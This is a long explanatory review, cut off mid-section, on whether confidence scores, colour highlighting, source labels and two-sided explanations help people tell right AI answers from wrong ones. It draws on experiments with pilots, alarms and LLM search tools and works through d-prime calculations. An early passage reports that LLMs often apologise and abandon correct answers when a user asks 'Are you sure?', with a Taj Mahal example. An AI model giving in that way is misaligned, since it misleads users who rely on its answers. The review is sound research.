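# Whether labelled sections, confidence tags and source labels help people judge the reliability of AI output

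## What a label must achieve and how studies measure it

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system that produces text by predicting the next piece of text. People use LLMs to look up facts, read documents and weigh decisions, and the answers are often right but sometimes wrong. Developers and researchers have therefore tried adding labels that indicate how far to rely on an answer, such as a percentage, a coloured phrase, a citation, or a heading that separates objections from supporting reasons. A label works if it helps people tell right statements from wrong ones. Making people more comfortable with the system, or more wary of it, is a different effect, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from studies that measured one effect and reported the other.

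### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

People who don't know a subject tend to hesitate, write vaguely or take a long time to reply. An LLM produces a false date with the same grammar and at the same speed as a true one, because it generates both by predicting text. Readers still rely on such clues when they judge LLM output. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers, lists fluency, length and speed as features that users treat as signs of accuracy.

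The habit of trusting confident-sounding answers comes from judging people. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a mock-trial study in which jurors rated more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert, and a later experiment in which people began to discount an overconfident eyewitness only with experience. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that time pressure makes the habit worse, as users rely on how an answer sounds and skip checking it.

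Asking the model again is a poor way to check an answer. LLMs often apologise and change an answer when a user challenges it, even if the first answer was right. In an illustration from Passi and colleagues, a model gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then changes it to Australia when the user asks "Are you sure?" To judge an answer, the reader needs information that its wording does not contain, which can come from their own knowledge, another source, or a label on the answer.

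### Three kinds of mark

Suppose a tenant gives an LLM her lease and asks whether she can move out on 30 June. Here is one invented answer, first plain and then with each kind of mark.

| Form | What the tenant reads |
|---|---|
| Plain | You can move out on 30 June. Your notice must reach the landlord by 30 April. |
| With confidence tags | You can move out on 30 June (70% likely to be right). Your notice must reach the landlord by 30 April (95% likely to be right). |
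| With provenance labels | You can move out on 30 June (the model's own inference). Your notice must reach the landlord by 30 April (lease, clause 8). |
| With labelled sections | You can move out on 30 June. Supporting point: clause 8 lets the tenant leave with two months' notice. Opposing point: clause 3 sets a minimum term of twelve months, which may run past June. |

A confidence tag is a number, colour or word that shows how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be right. A provenance label shows whether a statement came from a document, the user's question, the model's own inference, a person or an AI. A labelled section is a part of the answer under a heading that names its role.

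If the minimum term runs until August, the first sentence of the answer is wrong. The 70% tag then gives the tenant a reason to hesitate but doesn't show her where the error is. The provenance label shows her which sentence has no clause behind it, but she still has to check it. The opposing point shows her the decisive clause. All three could also accompany the same error and do nothing, or do harm. The tag could read 95%, the label could accurately cite clause 8 for a conclusion that clause 3 defeats, and the opposing point could be a weak one about the deposit. A mark therefore has to correspond to the errors and people have to act on it, and an experiment has to observe directly whether they do.

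### Reliance, calibration and discrimination

People rely on AI appropriately when they accept its correct statements and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong statement is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

These definitions assume that somebody knows the truth and that a statement is wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues warn that LLM output often fits neither assumption. They also cite an objection from Fok and Weld. If a person is right 60% of the time at a task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person who follows the AI has acted sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. On this view, reliance should be judged by what the person could expect beforehand. The objection is sound when someone is choosing a general policy for using a system, but it applies less to experiments on labels, because labels are meant to improve on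 a general policy by showing when the AI is more likely to be wrong.

Two further terms, calibration and discrimination, apply both to tags and to people's own estimates. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If tags are well calibrated, about 70% of the statements tagged 70% are right. A common score for calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Discrimination is how well a person or a tag separates right statements from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) define both scores this way in *What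 Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

Confidence tags can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a tag of "80%" on every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because nobody can use it to choose among the answers. Tagging each right answer "60%" and each wrong one "50%" gives perfect discrimination but very poor calibration, with an average error of 42 percentage points. The second set of tags is far more useful to someone who must decide answer by answer, provided they learn that "60%" marks right answers and "50%" marks wrong ones.

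### Separating better judgement from more acceptance

Studies must separate discrimination from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject statements whether or not they are right. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1940s and 1950s, provides the tools to do this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to how people spot inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used it to analyse how people take AI advice.

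The theory pictures each answer as leaving an impression of correctness, stronger or weaker, in the person's mind. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap. The person accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Let H be the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. The first measure, d-prime, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. At 0 the person accepts both at the same rate. The second, the criterion c, locates the threshold. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance, a positive c a leaning towards rejection. Both formulas assume that the impressions follow normal curves of equal spread.

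Three hypothetical groups of readers judge the 100 answers described earlier, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The first group sees no labels. The second sees a green tick beside every answer. The third sees an amber flag on 34 answers, 14 of them wrong and 20 right, and rejects all 34 and no others.

| | No label | Green tick on all | Amber flag on some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) | 60 (75%) |
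| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) | 6 (30%) |
| Answers accepted in all | 66 | 82 | 66 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 66 | 74 | 74 |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| c | −0.26 | −0.78 | −0.08 |

The tick and the flag both raise the number of correct decisions from 66 to 74. The tick does this only by making people accept more answers, which helps because 80 of the 100 answers are right. It leaves d′ unchanged, and someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80, better than any of the three groups. The flag more than doubles d′. Total acceptance is just as misleading as the number of correct decisions, since it is 66 both with no label and with the flag, even though the flag cuts the number of wrong answers accepted from ten to six.

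Which label is better depends on the stakes. The flag leads readers to reject 20 right answers, and the tick only 12. If accepting a wrong answer is just as harmful as rejecting a right one, the two labels are equally good. For drug doses, where accepting a wrong answer is plainly more harmful, the flag is better. A shift in c is not always a fault either. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice. A single sentence about the system's track record might persuade them to do that, without labels on individual answers.

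When most of the AI's answers are right, a label that merely makes people accept more answers can seem to improve their judgment. Experimenters can prevent this by fixing the share of right answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave each participant eight hard science and mathematics problems, with four right AI answers and four wrong ones. People shown only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, they accepted 74.0% and 58.0%, and with points both for and against it, 67.7% and 46.9%. The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation improved discrimination, but d′, which measures discrimination, was higher with both explanations. It was about 0.16 for the bare answer, 0.44 for the one-sided explanation and 0.54 for the two-sided one.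 The corresponding values of c, which is lower when people accept more readily, were −0.18, −0.42 and −0.19. The one-sided explanation therefore mostly raised acceptance, but it may also have helped people a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, differences in d′ of this size could easily be chance.

Small tests also cause a technical problem, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, and a careful participant may well reject all four wrong answers. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials, so zero acceptances out of four count as 10%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's attempts to tell AI teammates from human ones.

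### Which decisions to count

A person who accepts a correct answer from an AI may already have believed it, so most experimenters ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's and let the person change their mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It lets researchers measure separately how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

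Berger and colleagues count in this way, using only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For studies that gave separate groups the task with and without AI, they estimate changes of mind from the difference between the groups. Across their datasets, people adopted 34% of right advice and rejected 80% of wrong advice. Those pooled rates imply a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which is a strong leaning towards rejection. The participants of Palod and colleagues leaned towards acceptance, but the two results are compatible, because people are reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to, and leaving out every case of agreement removes most of the easy acceptances. Since c depends so much on a study's design, it is safest to compare it between groups within a single experiment.

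### Why trust ratings cannot settle the matter

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system, how useful they found the label or which version they prefer. Trust is an attitude and doesn't always match reliance, which is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis describe mismatches in both directions: people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Even when trust and reliance rise together, the label may have increased both regardless of whether the output is correct.

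In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of responses, more than any other kind, but they also accepted more wrong answers in that condition than in any other. People can also judge an assistant soundly but only partly act on that judgement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people's ratings of helpfulness and accuracy broadly reflected which assistant was unreliable, but that assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time after four consistent errors.

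Ease of use and preference affect whether people keep a label switched on, but not whether it identifies errors. Self-reports avoid this problem when participants estimate the probability that each AI answer is right, because researchers can compare those estimates with the truth and measure their calibration and discrimination, as they would for any tag.

### The limit set by the signal behind the label

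Every label is based on some signal, such as a generation probability (the probability that the model assigned to a word as it wrote it), a search result or a second model's verdict. If the signal does not differ between right and wrong answers, no choice of colour or wording can make the label differ between them. This follows from a general result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information the signal did not contain. Processing can lose information, as when a designer reduces a fine-grained score to green and amber.

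A label therefore has its own d′, just as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) assigns one to a warning system. The amber flag above has a d′ of 1.20, so readers who follow only the flag will reach 1.20. They could do better by also using what they know. If their own impressions (d′ of 0.52) were independent of the score behind the flag, an ideal weighting of the score and those impressions would raise their d′ modestly, to about 1.3.

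When errors are rare, even a fairly good signal can produce an annoying label. Of the 34 amber flags, 20 mark right answers. If 95 of the 100 answers were right and the system flagged right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would flag about 24 right answers and three or four wrong ones. Readers might reasonably start ignoring the flag.

Citations and links are a partial exception to the limit. If a tenant doesn't check the label "lease, clause 8", it is only as reliable as the process that attached it. But a tenant who opens the lease and goes on to read clause 3 gets information that the label did not contain. How much such a label helps then depends on verification behaviour, which is what people do to check an answer, such as opening a link, searching or asking again. An experiment that records only the final decision cannot show whether people checked the answer.

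## Confidence scores shown beside a recommendation

The simplest confidence tag is a single score showing how sure the system is of its whole recommendation, which people see before deciding whether to follow the advice. Researchers tested such scores with pilots and in control-room tasks long before LLMs existed. The systems they tested each gave one definite conclusion, so they could count how often people followed right and wrong advice.

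### Pilots and the icing aid

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane. The two stalls need nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis makes the problem worse. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports a simulator experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches, some with an aid and some without. Pilots handled the ice better when the aid gave accurate information. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if the display gave commands instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

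McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots used a decision aid better when they knew how confident it was at each moment. The aid used a neural network to detect icing and help pilots deal with it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

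This is good evidence, because a stall is a real failure of performance and the pilots were experts. Both groups knew how reliable the aid was overall, so the benefit came from learning how reliable it was at a given moment. The pilots could also tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether a recovery was working, and a low score may have made them readier to act on what they saw.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that many of the pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. Following that rule helps them avoid wrong advice, but they also reject correct advice when the display shows low confidence.

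### Alarms that people ignore

An ordinary alarm is a cruder tag with only two levels, silent and sounding. How far it deserves a response depends on its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true:

PPV = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Designers often set an alarm's threshold low so that it misses few real faults, which produces many false alarms and a low positive predictive value. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. People who hear many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

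Ignoring alarms can be sensible. If a needless response and a missed fault are equally bad, someone with no other information should answer every alarm when the PPV (the share of alarms that are true) is above 50% and none when it is below. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe an earlier experiment by Bliss and colleagues with PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%. Most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a habit known as probability matching, and only about 10% answered all or none. At a PPV of 75%, matching lowers accuracy, because answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

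Graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, add levels such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with two graded ones. Forty-four students monitored containers in a simulated chemical plant while also doing arithmetic. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container that set off an alert, and they lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for an ignored fault. All three systems were equally good at distinguishing faults from normal readings (d′ = 1.7) and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. Before the test, the students practised with feedback and learned how often an alert of each colour signalled a real fault.

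The students knew only the colour of each container, so the average number of mistakes can be calculated from their response rates. The last two rows below give the results.

| | Red only | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were true | 43% | red 88%, yellow 29% | red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% |
| Alerts answered | 38 of 68 | red 16 of 16, yellow 12 of 52 | red 16 of 16, amber 12 of 18, yellow 1 of 34 |
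| Needless repairs | 21.8 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Alerted faults ignored | 12.8 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

Students using the ordinary alarm made about 35 mistakes, more than the 29 they would have made by ignoring every alert. The graded alarms were no better at detecting faults, but they passed on more of what the detector had measured, and the students used this to choose which alerts to answer. With either graded system, students would have done best by answering red and ignoring yellow, which would have produced 17 mistakes. Students with two colours made about 22 because they still answered nearly a quarter of the yellow alerts. Students with three colours made about 18.

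Wiczorek and colleagues found that the graded alarms significantly reduced needless repairs but not missed faults, which matter more for safety. They also warn that the third colour may not have caused the improvement. Students almost never responded to yellow alarms, so they may have treated yellow like green, and an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well.

An earlier experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), tested people on the same pair of tasks. With an ordinary alarm, participants answered about 70% of alerts. With a graded alarm, they answered 99% of red alerts and 31% of warnings, or 47% of alerts overall. They ignored more alerts with the graded alarm, but mostly ones that were likely to be false.

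### Why better-adjusted trust may not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran two experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which people and the AI performed about equally well alone. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case. According to the summary in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people trusted the AI more when its score was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. This adjustment was not enough to make the joint decisions more accurate, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that people may also need knowledge that the AI lacks.

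A simple model shows why. Suppose the person must choose between their own answer and the AI's. At score level s, the AI is right with probability a(s) and the person with probability h(s), and p(s) is the share of cases at that level. Someone who always picks the more accurate source at each level will be right at the rate

Σ p(s) × max[a(s), h(s)]

Someone who sees no score can at best follow whichever source is more accurate overall:

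max[Σ p(s) a(s), Σ p(s) h(s)]

A confidence score makes people's decisions more accurate only if the AI is more accurate than the person at one score level and less accurate at another. In the hypothetical cases below, half the recommendations have a high score and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a low score and are right 60% of the time.

| The person's own accuracy | Best result without scores | Best result with scores |
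|---|---|---|
| 70% at both levels | 75% | 80% |
| 50% at both levels | 75% | 75% |
| 85% on high-score cases, 55% on low-score cases | 75% | 75% |

In the first case, the person should follow recommendations with high scores and override those with low ones. In the second, the person is less accurate than the AI even when its score is low, so overriding it would reduce accuracy. In the last, the person is fairly good overall but struggles with the same cases as the AI. A perfectly calibrated score then helps them recognize when the AI is likely to be wrong, but doesn't give them a better answer. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the AI would be right 75% of the time whether the score was high or low, and even the first person would gain nothing from it.

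People can do better than this model allows if they combine the score with evidence about the particular case. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily the vehicle could be detected. A system recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also said whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told these students that "highly" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat" meant 60%, which matched the system's actual accuracy.

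The tags changed how readily students accepted recommendations but did not improve their overall ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Students accepted 91% of right recommendations tagged as highly confident and rejected 64% of wrong ones. For those tagged as somewhat confident, the figures were 87% and 74%, and correct decisions took longer. The threshold for acceptance, c, was −0.23 at lower confidence and −0.53 at higher confidence. Discrimination, d′, was 1.98 for students with tags and 1.99 for those without.

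Part of the explanation is that the students could already judge the recommendations well from the mission data, so the tags had little to add. By a signal-detection calculation, even an ideal decision-maker with their d′ would be right on only 88.7% of missions with tags, compared with 87.1% without them, if both kinds of error were equally bad. The students also reacted too weakly to the tags, shifting their threshold only about a third as far as the ideal decision-maker would. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how much scores could help people who have weaker evidence of their own.

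Information about the system's reasoning helped more. When a display showed how the system had calculated its recommendation, the students' d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. They could look for an environmental factor that the system had missed, such as rain on a vehicle's route. The display also made them more inclined to agree with the system, and they did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations. It did not help them use the confidence tags better.

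Changing the format of a confidence score may not help people use the advice better. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image had more orange or blue dots, with advice from an aid. The aid expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage, and none of these formats improved people's use of its advice.

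### When the score is wrong

Fregosi and colleagues studied the effect of misleading confidence scores. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer and rated their own confidence, then saw advice from what appeared to be an AI. A phrase in Italian stated that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. Participants could then change their answer and confidence rating, and they rated how useful the advice was.

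The researchers scripted the advice in advance, making it right for ten puzzles and wrong for ten. The confidence score matched the accuracy of the advice in eight puzzles, where the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The score was misleading in seven, where the advice was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The remaining five had medium confidence. The researchers did not tell participants that some scores were misleading, and none of the first three puzzles had wrong advice or a misleading score.

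When the score matched the truth, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from their first answer to their final one (95% confidence interval 18 to 23). When the score was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points (95% confidence interval about 0 to 4). A combined measure of appropriate reliance was 0.47 for matching scores and 0.25 for misleading ones.

Two further measures show how people went wrong. Automation bias is the ratio of how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept their answer. Conservatism bias is the ratio of how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice to how often they adopted it. A ratio of 1 means the two responses were equally common, and higher values are worse.

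| Confidence shown | Automation bias (95% interval) | Conservatism bias (95% interval) | Usefulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 0.53 (0.44–0.65) | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.07 (0.05–0.12) | 1.44 (1.11–1.86) | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 5.96 (4.73–7.51) | 1.87 |

Overconfident scores led more people to give up right answers, although most kept them. Underconfident scores had a larger effect on this scale, because people who started with a wrong answer mostly rejected right advice when its confidence score was low. Underconfident scores can therefore also do serious harm, particularly when people are poor at the task. In a pilot study, participants solved only about 26% of the puzzles without help, little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

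The 20-point gain doesn't show how much a well-calibrated score would improve decisions. The experiment had no group that received advice without scores, so the gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. Wrong advice with a low score can stop someone from making a mistake but can't supply the right answer, so nearly all the gain must have come from right advice with high confidence. The matching and misleading scores also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may have affected the results.

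The study also uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, judging each score by whether that particular answer was right. A system that is well calibrated in the usual sense will still be wrong on about ten of every 100 answers it scores at 90%, and this experiment would count each of those ten scores as miscalibrated. A real system could avoid such scores only if it knew which of its answers were wrong. The experiment shows how people respond when individual scores match or contradict the truth, which is closer to a test of discrimination, meaning how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

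Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed that some scores were wrong, but the evidence is weak. Participants rated advice with matching scores as slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09, p = 0.002). This difference is about a fifth of the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence advice, and could arise if the matching set merely contained a larger share of high scores. Participants were also more likely to reject correct advice when its score was misleading. But a misleading score on correct advice is by definition a low one, so they may simply have been following the score. The experiment did not ask people directly whether they thought a score was wrong.

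Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's decisions. This is plausible if people react too weakly to accurate scores, as the students choosing vehicles did. But exaggerating a score only helps if the score is high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Exaggerating a high score on a wrong answer would make people more likely to accept the answer.

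### What people can do with a low score

People can also ignore a correct score. In Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), participants could inspect roads for potholes themselves or leave the task to a drone. In bad weather, an indicator showed a large drop in the drone's reliability, and the screen and sound effects made the change in weather obvious. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the drone, even though they would have done better themselves. Four other groups also received a prompt when the system detected that they were relying on the drone inappropriately. All four had a higher d′ in bad weather, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group with a verbal prompt. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

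The indicator was accurate and the participants had a better option, so neither condition in the model above explains the failure. A continuous display was enough for McGuirl and Sarter's instructor pilots, but they were experts and could see the effect of each recovery on the aircraft. Less experienced people may need a signal at the moment they should change what they are doing.

Someone who doubts a recommendation also needs a way to check it. Manzey and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 256 participants, using alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left a substantial number unanswered, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect. In the second, participants could compare an alarm with the underlying data, though checking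 took time away from another task. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The benefit remained when checking required more effort, but it changed when participants had an additional task to do at the same time.

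## Red and green highlighting in an AI search tool

A confidence score for a whole recommendation does not show which part of it is wrong. When an LLM compares two cars, its answer may contain four measurements and some arithmetic, and one wrong measurement can make the conclusion wrong. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether colouring individual measurements helps people catch such errors. The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the second used the older GPT-3. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the experiments are more useful as evidence about people than about LLMs.

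### How people missed the error without colour

In the first experiment, 90 online participants chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. For each of five pairs of SUVs, they had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length, with the rear seats folded down. One group used an ordinary search engine. The other, with 51 people, used an LLM tool that answered in prose without links. Participants could send up to ten queries for each pair.

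The first four pairs were easy for the LLM. The fifth, which was the same for everyone, included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The LLM tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

People using the LLM tool took about 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using ordinary search. The two groups were about equally accurate on the easy pairs (95% and 92% correct). On the fifth pair, 47% of people using the LLM tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

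All 51 people in the LLM group chose whichever vehicle the tool's answers favoured. Of the 30 who sent a single query, 23 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle, as did four of the ten who sent two queries. The 11 who sent four or more queries got only correct answers and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again, so the people who chose correctly had avoided the error through the wording of their queries rather than caught it. Most of the 23 had pasted the question from the instructions, while the seven who succeeded with one query had mostly put it in their own words.

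Participants could have noticed the error. In an earlier account of the experiments, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) point out that the wrong figure was abnormally small. Yet the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable, and the LLM group enjoyed the experience much more (4.4 out of 5, against 3.1).

### What the colours changed

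The second experiment had 120 participants, who all used the same LLM tool and received the same text for the same query. One group saw plain text, another saw each measurement highlighted in red or green, and a third saw only the red highlighting. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if its generation probability (the probability the model gave it while writing) was 50% or less, and in green if it was higher. For a figure such as 47.2, the tool used only the probability of "47". The researchers had piloted schemes with more than two colours, but these worked less well.

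Each participant compared three pairs of SUVs, two easy and one hard. The hard pair again tended to produce a wrong cargo figure.

| | No colour | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on the hard pair | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Average queries on each easy pair | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average queries on the hard pair | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Reliability rating (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
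| Experience rating (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Compared with plain text, both kinds of colouring roughly doubled the share of correct choices on the hard pair, and both increases were statistically significant. Accuracy on the easy pairs was high in all three groups. None of the differences in ratings was significant, so asking people only for their opinions would not have revealed the benefit.

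The colours worked because people sent follow-up queries. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, because they were the most exposed to the error. In the group without colour, 19 people did this on both the second pair and the third. All 19 got a right answer on the second pair and a wrong one on the third, but only two sent a meaningful follow-up query each time. In the two groups with colour, five of 24 people followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third.

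Like acceptance rates, follow-up rates can be analysed with d′, which here measures how well people's checking separated wrong answers from right ones. Without colour, people checked 11% of answers whether they were right or wrong, which gives a d′ of 0. With colour, they checked 21% on the second pair and 48% on the third, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 if all the second-pair answers were right and all the third-pair answers wrong. The colours therefore increased checking most where it was needed, although people also spent more time on the hard pair. Even so, about half of the people most exposed to the error did not follow up, and more than 40% of those shown colours chose the wrong vehicle.

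### How far the result depends on the set-up

The researchers made the errors coincide with low confidence. They put the true measurements into the tool's hidden instructions for every query except the first one about the hard pair. GPT-3 copied the measurements it was given with high probability, so they appeared in green. Without them, it often gave a wrong figure with low probability, which appeared in red. This is a sensible way to test how people react to a good warning, but it doesn't show how often generation probability provides one.

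A model can also assign a high probability to a false figure, for instance because the seats-up measurement appears often in its training data. Nobody knows what colour the 4Runner error would have had in the first experiment, because GPT-3.5 did not make its probabilities available. If red had marked only half of the wrong figures on the hard pair, and people had treated the other half as the group without colour did, about 40% would have chosen correctly, instead of 53% to 58%. The share would be even lower if green made people more confident in a wrong figure.

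Checking was also unusually effective in this experiment because the tool had the true measurements from the second query onwards. Anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. Outside the experiment, a model may repeat its mistake. Even this tool was set to give the same answer to an identical query as long as its instructions stayed the same. Participants who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, which suggests that some of them wanted a better way to check than asking the same tool again.

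Because checking was so reliable, the experiment could not show much harm from false warnings. Someone who saw a correct measurement highlighted in red would spend a minute checking it and find that it was right. When people cannot check, they may reject the answer instead. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an LLM's output reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

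The coloured items were also single numbers that decided the choice, so a participant who saw red on a cargo figure knew what was in doubt and what to ask next. A reader gets much less guidance from a red phrase in the middle of a legal argument. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested uncertainty highlighting on numerical estimates and on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. On the estimates, people who saw highlights were less likely to adopt the AI's figure in full. Results from one task may not carry over to others, according to the paper.

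All the evidence that highlighting helps comes from one difficult comparison. The wrong figure in the second experiment was again suspiciously small for a large SUV, so red may have worked partly by making people look at a number that seemed odd once they noticed it. People might have missed a more plausible error even on a second look. Spatharioti and colleagues suggest that people may not bother to check when an approximate figure is good enough, such as when they look up the calories in a food.

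### Red alone or red with green

The difference between 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone is too small to show that either design works better. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 22 percentage points.

If every measurement is either red or green, the red-only design gives the same information as the red-and-green one, because a reader who knows the rule can treat uncoloured measurements as green. The green matters only if readers don't know the rule, or if the colour itself affects them. It could reassure people that the tool had assessed a figure, but it could also make them more willing to accept a wrong one. In an experiment on answers divided into reasoning points, word-level shading raised agreement with the AI.

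Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, compared similar designs in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Some participants saw answers from Google's AI search with low-confidence text highlighted in orange, and some saw answers that also had high-confidence text highlighted in green. Both designs lowered people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and orange alone lowered both by more. But Li and Aral deliberately kept the design features independent of the quality of the information, and they measured trust, not whether people made correct decisions. The highlighting made people more sceptical, which may or may not improve their judgement.

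People who saw the colours in Li and Aral's experiment also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, whereas Spatharioti's participants spent more time and sent more queries. The tasks probably explain the difference. Spatharioti's participants had to make a choice with a correct answer, and they could search again if they had doubts. Li and Aral's participants only had to rate an answer, so if they distrusted it they could give it a low rating and move on.

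People may also prefer a design for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared colouring every part of an answer on a scale from red to green with colouring only the parts that scored below 0.5. Participants preferred the full colouring, but they were rating the designs, not using them to make decisions.

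### The same signal in computer code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights that were based on generation probability and not deliberately placed on errors. Thirty programmers at a large American technology company each corrected three short programs that contained mistakes and were written by Codex, an OpenAI model for code. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run unit tests, which automatically check whether a program gives the right output.

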